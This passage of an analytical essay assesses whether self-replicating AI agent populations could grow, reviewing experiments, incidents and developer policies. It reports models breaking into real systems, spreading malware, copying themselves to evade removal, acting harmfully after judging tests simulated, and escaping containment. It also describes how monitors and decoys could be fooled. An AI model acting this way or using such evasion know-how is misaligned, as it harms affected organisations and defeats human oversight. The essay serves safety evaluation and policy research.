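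Seven runs can rule out only a strong tendency to replicate. A model that tried to copy itself in 10% of such runs would still have a 48% chance of making no attempt in seven. The assessment also leaves out a separate incident that UK AISI reported in its testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess that incident later.

The incidents show why laboratory tests may misjudge a model's propensity for harmful action. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misconduct this severe. When its researchers later recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows how often they would act harmfully in a real system. Small changes to the instructions also affect behavior.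 Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed with the attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it.

### Obtaining weights or access

Gaining access is the first part of the success probability q. Palisade's agents and the worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built both took over machines with planted weaknesses. The Claude incidents add evidence from real organizations, where nobody had planted weaknesses. Anthropic picked these incidents out of a huge number of transcripts because the models had gained access, so they don't provide a success rate.

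In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. One successful attack can therefore give access to many machines, as a high yield requires. But the 15 systems added no units, because a single instance of Claude did all the work.

Neither Pan's nor Zhang's experiments required a model to steal weights. Pan and colleagues used open-weight models and put the files on the machine where each agent started. Zhang and colleagues also tested closed models, but reached them through an API, so each "copy" of Claude or GPT was a new program that called the same model on the company's servers. Pan and colleagues left out closed models because the original and the copy would both stop if the company turned off its servers.

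These tests represent the step of obtaining weights reasonably well for open-weight models, since anyone can usually download the weights. They provide no evidence about the hardest part of the step for closed models, which is getting the weights past the developer's security.

### Starting a working copy

Pan and colleagues tested 32 AI systems ten times each, and 11 copied themselves at least once. Systems built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B did best, with seven successes each. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model with about 14 billion parameters, succeeded three times.

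The researchers gave each agent a command line and a short instruction to replicate itself. The agent had to log in to a service that allocated a second computing environment, transfer its weights and code there, install missing software, and start both the model and the program that turns it into an agent. The last requirement makes the test stricter than some earlier ones, in which OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked their models to install Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, instead of copying themselves.

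In other respects the test was easier than replication outside a laboratory. The instruction included the address of the login service and the login details. The new environment already had a suitable graphics processor and was on the same physical server as the original. The agent's files included scripts for starting the model. The results are therefore evidence only about the last part of q, the chance of installing a copy once a suitable machine is available.

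Pan and colleagues argue that companies have underestimated their models by testing them with unsuitable software and instructions. This is plausible, since all 32 systems in the Pan study used weaker models than the best then available. But the argument does not resolve the objection to the study's set-up, because testing with better instructions cannot measure how often an agent would find and get into a machine without help.

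Ten trials per system also give only a rough estimate of its success rate. For a system that succeeded seven times, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%. A system with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten trials about a third of the time. Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may therefore have been able to copy themselves, which weakens the claim that self-replication appears only above a certain score on a general test of ability. According to BGR, Qwen2.5-72B copied itself in nine of ten trials in the group's first study, but no system in the second study succeeded more than seven times. Chance or a change in set-up could explain the difference.

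Anthropic's October 2026 experiments, by Zhou and Freeman, tested more varied hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that Qwen3.5-9B could set up a server for running a model on eight of nine types of machine, from small hobbyist boards to data center processors. The researchers also ran a larger model, Gemma 4 26B, on 15 cheap Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to hold the model, so they spread it across all 15, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second.

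In a population model, those 15 boxes make up at most one unit, which would produce about 34,000 tokens a day at that speed. If an attempt to take over another machine required 300 requests with 300-token answers, writing the answers alone would take 2.7 days. Installing a model on cheap hardware can therefore increase the number of places where a unit could run, but also make each attempt, whose length is τ, take much longer.

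### Paying for the copy

In the tests by Pan and by Zhang, the researchers supplied the computing power. Pan and colleagues gave the larger models two hours to finish, which would cost $2–4 at $1–2 an hour for the processor that hosted the copy. Keeping a copy on a rented A100 for 30 days would cost about $1,080 at $1.50 an hour, the midpoint of that range, and neither experiment tested whether a copy could earn that much. Tests that measure income don't require the agent to copy itself.

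In one incident on the real internet, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When this failed, it found a free email service and continued. The incident shows that a failed payment does not necessarily stop an agent, because the agent may find a free alternative. In the growth equation for earnings, a free alternative would lower F, the cost of starting a unit. The incident provides no evidence about r, the regular income needed to cover the rent, because an email address, unlike a graphics processor, costs nothing to maintain.

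For units on other people's television boxes, which pay no rent, this step largely drops out.

### Keeping it running

Most tests end as soon as the new copy responds. Pan and colleagues sent each copy a greeting, counted a reply as success and then deleted the copy. This procedure provides no information about the loss fraction μ.

Zhang and colleagues' second test included a process that removed copies. Only seven of the 21 variants ever created a separate deployment that this process didn't affect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with seven successes in ten trials. Qwen2.5-72B kept adding copies to the original deployment even as it detected their number falling. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes one case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a stable replacement, detected that the original was still shrinking, and built a second, unnecessary replacement.

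These failures suggest that many of the models could make copies but could not tell which copies would last. However, all of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the removal process was a simple program that never looked for copies elsewhere, whereas human defenders would search more widely. The totals are also unsuitable for estimating yield because they evidently leave out some copies. Qwen2.5-72B launched copies in 80% of trials, yet its recorded total is zero.

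A developer can miss unauthorized activity for months. One of the Claude incidents occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no other cases of similar severity. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behavior. But another type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led that monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Such monitors raise μ only for units on the developer's own systems, while a copy on someone else's machine faces whatever defenses that machine's owner has.

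A unit spread over many weak devices would be especially fragile. If each of the 15 television boxes had a 1% daily chance of being unplugged or reset by its owner, the chance of at least one failing on a given day would be 14%. The model would then stop until a replacement or spare box took over.

### Getting the copy to repeat the process

Growth depends on whether q and κ fall in later generations. In one scenario from the first Pan study, the model had to copy itself and set up its copy to do the same, which BGR calls a chain of replication. In Palisade's chain across four machines, each step also involved a real break-in.

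Anthropic's network experiment used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, each with an entry point that required no password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread an agent to all eight machines in four of five trials and to seven in the other.

Because GLM-5.2's weights exceed a terabyte, it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each device instead of copying itself. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread, and the Llama installations could not have continued by themselves. In a population model, this amounts to one capable unit that leaves behind captured machines.

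The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The forecast extrapolates from simplified tests, so it is more informative about installing models than about breaking into devices with ordinary protection.

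Qwen3.5-9B's success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when it passed notes on to its successors, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. Palisade's later copies became worse at installation, perhaps because they inherited untidy machines. Good notes might prevent or reverse such a decline. Cadotte says that proving evolution in a deployed population would require showing that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. Better notes could have that effect, but the Qwen experiment had no competing lineages.

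Centrum.cz also reports that setting up the smaller model took between 28 and 51 hours. If every unit always had a target waiting, broke in instantly and was never caught, the population would double in two to four days at a 45% success rate, and in about one and a half to two and a half days at 84%. Any time spent searching, and any losses, would slow growth.

Even a large population of this kind would have little computing power. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of hacked devices about the size of Kimwolf, an existing botnet, could hold 133,000 copies with a combined output of at most about 40 H100 processors. Renting that much computing power would cost $2,400 to $3,840 a day at the prices Air and colleagues quote. The number of copies would therefore be a poor guide to what the population could do, although defenders would still have to clean a vast number of devices.

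### Why the separate results cannot be multiplied

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, estimates the adaptive worm's chance of completing every step by multiplying its success rates. The worm found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it 53% of the time and then installed a copy 88% of the time, which gives 37%. This is a reasonable estimate for a single attempt if each rate counts only attempts that had passed the previous step.

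Multiplying the success rates from separate tests can give the wrong overall rate, because success at one step can be correlated with success at the next. Suppose half of all machines are easy targets, on which each of three steps works 90% of the time, and half are hard targets, on which each works 10% of the time. Three separate tests would each give an average of 50%, and the product would be 12.5%. But 36.5% of attempts would succeed, because an attempt that passes the first step is probably on an easy machine. The product can also be too high. Testing each step from a clean starting point leaves out any damage that an agent's earlier improvisations do to its later chances. Such damage may have occurred on Palisade's later machines.

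Retries increase the share of machines reached. With a 37% chance of success per attempt, two independent tries at each machine would leave a copy on about 60% of them. The worm reached 62% of its network in a week. If it made many more than two tries per machine, some machines must have been much harder to copy to than others, and more tries at those would have added little.

A best-of-ten score, such as RepliBench's, counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A score of 50% could mean that the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it has about a 7% chance per attempt on every task. If replication requires four independent steps, each with a best-of-ten score of 50%, a model with ten tries at each step has a 6% chance of getting through all four. With one try at each step, the chance is still 6% in the first case but about one in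 50,000 in the second.

Growth equations use the success rate per attempt, q. An analyst could substitute a best-of-ten score only by extending the period τ to cover all ten attempts and counting losses over that whole period. If each attempt takes a day and 2% of units are lost daily, about 18% are lost over ten attempts. The extra attempts may also raise losses by alerting defenders.

Strength on one step cannot make up for failure on another. A model that passes 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families still cannot replicate if the other five include a step it cannot work around. The best results also come from different systems, so multiplying the best scores would describe a system that nobody has tested. GLM-5.2 spread across a network but was too big for the devices it took over, while Qwen3.5-9B could set up models on small machines but could not complete the sequence by itself.

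The table sets out the evidence for each step and the main gap that remains.

| Step | Quantity it informs | Main evidence | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to replicate | Propensity, *a* | 11 of 21 model variants made too many copies under a termination threat (Zhang and colleagues); seven runs with open internet access produced no rogue population (Anthropic) | How often deployed models try without pressure or instructions |
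| Obtaining weights or access | First part of q; κ if one success opens many machines | Claude models entered real outside systems (Anthropic) | Success rate on ordinary targets; theft of closed weights from a developer |
| Starting a working copy | Last part of q; τ | 11 of 32 systems copied themselves at least once in ten trials (Pan and colleagues) | The same success without supplied access and hardware |
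| Paying for it | r, c and F | Mythos 5 failed to pay for a phone number but found a free alternative (Anthropic) | Income and running cost of one system that also replicates |
| Keeping it running | μ | 7 of 21 variants created a deployment that escaped automatic removal (Zhang and colleagues) | Survival for weeks against people who are looking |
| Repeating the process | Whether q and κ last across generations | GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials but installed a weaker model (Tom's Hardware) | Many generations of copies that run their own model and find their own targets |

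## Testing whether a population would grow

A system could pass a test at every one of these steps and still start a population that dies out. With Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate on the first Palisade server, q would be about 8% if one attempt in ten found a usable machine. With a yield of 1, the population would shrink whenever it lost more than 8% of its units per attempt. The Palisade experiments did not measure how often attempts find a usable machine or how often units are lost.

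Failing a test is not conclusive either. A group of 16 agents may fall short of break-even when several hundred would exceed it. Cadotte adds that a population can shrink under each of two sets of conditions and still grow when they alternate. Suppose every unit lasts one week. In odd weeks, each unit on a stolen machine starts two units on rented machines, and units on rented machines start none. In even weeks, the roles reverse. If either week's conditions continued, the population would die out within two weeks. When the conditions alternate, a population that starts on stolen machines in an odd week doubles every week. In a less extreme version of Cadotte's own example, 58 of the 256 possible eight-generation schedules lead to long-run growth when repeated. Defenders who cracked down on stolen machines one week and rented ones the next could create such a pattern, so testers should vary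 the conditions during a test.

### Experiments that count additions and losses

The most direct test is to let a population run on a sealed network and count how many units it adds and loses. Some benchmarks already test part of this process. One family of tasks in RepliBench, by Black and colleagues, tests whether a copy can repeat the replication task, and *SOCK* scores persistence as well as copying.

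In the running example, such a test would take about eight weeks with 50 units. Each unit adds 0.3 units a week and has a 20% weekly chance of being lost, so 60% of all changes are additions, compared with 50% at break-even. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive and 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*), researchers would have to observe about 195 additions and losses. Renting an A100 for each unit would cost about $98,000, excluding the spare machines for the population to expand into. If weekly losses were 25%, the test would have to be more than four times as large. These figures assume that units succeed and fail independently. If 50 units were lost because one account closed, those losses would count as only one independent observation.

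The loss rate in a sealed network depends on who is trying to remove the units. Testers could hire security staff, give them ordinary monitoring tools and hide the rogue units among legitimate AI workloads. Without those workloads, detection would look too easy. Staff would also search harder than usual if they knew a test was in progress. Running the exercise for months without announcing the start date would reduce this bias.

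To measure income, testers could charge each unit the real price of its computing and let it sell work to simulated customers with a limited total budget. Units that ran out of money would shut down. This would measure earnings and costs for the same system and show how quickly income falls as the population grows. The main risk is that simulated customers would pay for work that real customers would reject. If they were as lenient as the Center for AI Safety's automated judge, a unit that really earned $35 a day would appear to earn $100. With rent at $36 a day, the test would show the population doubling every three days when its units would really be slowly running out of money.

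### Ecological red teaming and population pacing

Red teaming means trying to make a system do something dangerous so that its developer can fix the problem first. Crawley and Tanaka propose *ecological red teaming*, which would test whether a population of AI agents can grow. Testers would measure how the success of hacking or self-exfiltration changes with group size. They would also estimate how many units the captured resources could support and how quickly defenders would shut units down.

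Most multi-agent tests keep the number of agents fixed. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Anthropic designed its test of three rival coding agents to mirror behavior it had already seen in real deployments. The test helps show how agents treat one another, but it cannot show whether 300 agents would be better than three at taking over machines.

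Under Crawley and Tanaka's other proposal, *population pacing*, a developer would gradually increase the number of deployed agents, measure their capability at each size and keep deployments below the estimated critical population size. It would repeat the estimate for every new generation of models, since a population of more capable agents may start growing at a smaller size. Deployments are currently much larger than the groups in published tests. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but its public multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16. Testers would have to double the group size more than nine times to get from 16 to 10,000.

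It is unclear which agents a limit should count. A company with 10,000 authorized agents has no rogue population until some of them begin to act without authorization. Keeping the total below the critical size would protect against all of them doing so together, but it could also prevent a lot of harmless work. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's July evaluation joined the attack on Hugging Face. A limit based on the number that could realistically communicate would be less restrictive, although the July agents built a communication channel that OpenAI had not intended. Pacing also can't limit an open-weight model, because its developer does not control how many copies other people run.

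### How many runs a group test needs

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, increasing the group from 16 agents to 64 raises the success probability from 10% to about 14.3%. The standard formula for the number of runs needed at each group size is

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success probabilities and m is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive and the 0.84 to 80% power. The numerator is about 1.67 and the denominator about 0.0018, so each group size needs about 920 runs. With 920 runs of 16 agents and 920 of 64, the experiment requires 73,600 agent runs. If each agent used one A100 for an hour, the processors alone would cost about $110,000, or about $660,000 for six hours.

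The table compares other group sizes on the same curve.

| Group sizes | Success probabilities | Runs per group size | Total agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 16 | 0.8% and 10% | 100 | 1,700 |
| 16 and 32 | 10% and 12.2% | 3,320 | 159,000 |
| 16 and 64 | 10% and 14.3% | 920 | 74,000 |
| 16 and 256 | 10% and 18.3% | 275 | 75,000 |
| 16 and 1,024 | 10% and 22.2% | 142 | 148,000 |

Comparing 16 agents with 256 costs about the same as comparing 16 with 64 and covers a much wider range. Comparing one agent with 16 is by far the cheapest, but results from small groups can be misleading. In the software test by Zhan and colleagues, going from one agent to eight brought much smaller gains than further increases did.

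Detecting that larger groups do better is also much easier than finding the critical size. After 920 runs at each of two group sizes, 16 and 64 agents, the 95% confidence interval for β would run from about 0.010 to 0.060. With the other inputs held fixed, the critical population size could then be anywhere from about 115 to 1.3 million. Testing a large group directly would also require many runs. In the example, a group of 256 succeeds 18.3% of the time, and distinguishing that from the break-even rate of 20% would take about 4,400 runs, or 1.1 million agent runs.

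The shape of the curve is another source of error. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to ten sets of benchmark results, and for one set it missed the measured success rates by an average of 4.6 percentage points. That is larger than the 4.3-point difference that testers could detect with 920 runs. More runs reduce random error but cannot correct a formula with the wrong shape, so testers would need results at several group sizes.

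These numbers make it impractical to keep every deployment just below a precisely known threshold. Population pacing is more realistic as a cautious rule that developers test a larger group before deploying one, and stop to investigate if success rises faster than expected.

### Keeping a large test contained

In ecological red teaming, groups of agents try to hack machines and start more agents. The largest and most capable groups are the most informative, but also the most likely to escape. Containment has already failed in two ways. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's tests had an open connection because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner.

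Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that six of the 141,006 runs in its first review were involved in such incidents. At that rate, a test with 73,600 agent runs would produce about three such runs. This estimate is rough, because the six runs took place in environments that were set up incorrectly, and each involved a single agent. A better-isolated test should have a lower rate, but a group of collaborating agents might find a way out that one agent would miss.

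Testers could reduce the danger by physically disconnecting the network, asking independent staff to check the isolation, and using credentials that work only inside the test. They could also set a maximum population and keep a power switch that agents cannot reach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI has taken steps in this direction since July, tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems and pausing its largest planned training run while it improved its safeguards.

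### Cheaper substitutes

Testers could score partial progress, which requires fewer runs because partial success is more common. This assumes that a system that completes more steps is closer to adding a unit. Palisade's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that this assumption can fail. Of the 37 runs that did not end in refusal, all gained full control of the server, 32 moved the weights and 26 launched the software that runs the model, but only 6 produced a working replica. Opus 4.6 launched the software in 34 of 36 runs, so a score for partial progress would put the two models fairly close together, although Opus 4.6 produced a working replica five times as often.

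Testers could also give one agent more computing time instead of adding agents. In OpenAI's results on writing exploits, Crawley and Tanaka's fit implies that a group of 16 produced about 4.5 times as much text as one agent. If agents help only by adding work, a single agent allowed to write 4.5 times as much should do about as well and cost much less to run than a large group. This method would miss any benefit from agents specializing or having access to different machines. Testers could compare the two methods on small groups before relying on it for large ones.

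Cadotte suggests limiting reproduction and then proving how much harm could result. Suppose that a company allows at most 10,000 copies over the life of a project, each copy has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of escaping, and each escaped unit leaves 0.5 successors on average. The expected total number of rogue units across all generations is then at most 20. This requires no large group test, but the company must show that its limits hold. To support the 1-in-1,000 figure with 95% confidence, it would need to observe about 3,000 copies without an escape. The method also assumes that escaped units don't help one another, and it doesn't protect against agents that people release on purpose.

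### Monitoring outside the laboratory

A *honeypot* is a decoy machine that attracts intruders and records what they do. One for rogue AI would need what looks like a graphics processor, enough storage for a model and a weakness that an agent could find. It would also have to block outgoing attacks, or it might help the population spread. A visit from an AI agent would be weak evidence of a rogue population, because criminals and security researchers use agents too. An intruder that installed a model and set it to search for more machines would be much stronger evidence.

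How much researchers can conclude from finding nothing depends on how many attempts the decoys would have caught. Suppose that researchers run 100 decoys among 30,000 real machines that a rogue unit could use, and that units choose between them at random. Each attempt has about a 1-in-300 chance of hitting a decoy, so 900 attempts would have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one. A month without a hit would therefore make it unlikely that rogue units were making more than 30 attempts a day. If units recognized and avoided 90% of decoys, that limit would rise to 300 a day. Neither limit would cover units that run on stolen accounts. To detect those, researchers could leave fake API keys where an intruder would find them and watch for anyone using one.

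Cloud providers could report how many unauthorized AI workloads they shut down, how long each had been running and how its operator paid. These reports would overstate how quickly defenders work, because they would omit the workloads nobody found. A company can avoid this bias by planting harmless test workloads and timing their discovery. If staff found 25 out of 50 within 14 days, the estimated daily loss rate, μ, would be about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%. Defenders could therefore estimate μ far better from 50 test workloads than they could estimate β from tens of thousands of agent runs.

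The field data so far are sparse but discouraging. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic contacted two of the three organizations affected by the incidents it disclosed in July 2026, and neither had noticed the intrusion. With only two cases, the true chance of detection could be as high as 78%. The earliest of the incidents occurred in April, but Anthropic did not begin the review that uncovered them until July 23. A rogue unit might be easier to find than these brief intrusions, because it would keep using its host's processor.

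### How developers' policies treat replication

Developers use test results mainly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes tests with thresholds that the company chooses in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so OpenAI also considers red teaming, expert opinion and outside evaluations. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and instructions may bring out more ability.

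The framework's highest tier for loss of control includes an example close to population growth, a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". But OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and in this example it doesn't specify how fast a model must expand or how strong the countermeasures must be.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, places autonomous replication in a research category for capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company is still developing threat models and tests for these capabilities. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.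 Replication could therefore fail to qualify only because it is not measurable.

Anthropic gives a different reason for its change. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company first used replication as a trigger because it wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats. By 2024 it had concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards. A model that reached the new checkpoint would instead receive further tests, and Anthropic would speed up preparing stronger safeguards. The July 2026 version still omits replication, and its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems and automated research.

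Google DeepMind has a similar policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

One of Anthropic's early warning tests shows why a developer might hesitate to base safeguards on such results. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the 2024 changes, describes a suite of five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model crossed the warning line if it passed at least half of the tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. A model could cross the line while failing most of its attempts, and the test did not measure losses or income.

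Other thresholds arguably already cover the most dangerous models. A population that steals its machines needs hacking skills, which OpenAI does track. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the highest threshold in that category, and this evidence helped prompt the stronger controls on the company's research systems. But a population that rents machines with money it earns honestly would not need to be good at hacking, so a test of cyber skills could miss it.

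Reactions to OpenAI's change were mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that some people welcomed the new framework's greater emphasis on autonomous replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also approved of the Research Categories, but cautioned that it might be hard to notice a model undermining its safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi rejected defending only against threats that people can describe in detail, and considered this approach especially unsuitable for replication. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticized Anthropic's 2024 policy for covering people stealing a model's weights but no longer covering a model exfiltrating its own weights.

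The critics have a good point that if a risk must be measurable before a company tracks it, the company has less reason to pay for the expensive experiments that would make it measurable. Growth may also be hard to reverse by the time it is easy to measure. But Anthropic was right that passing a copying test should not automatically trigger strict safeguards, because the test leaves out most of what determines growth. Its 2024 checkpoint was a sensible compromise, since success at copying would have led to more testing. A revived version could require developers to measure losses, income and the effect of group size before deploying large numbers of agents. OpenAI could add this requirement to the next version of its framework, which it was preparing as of August 2026, according to eWeek.
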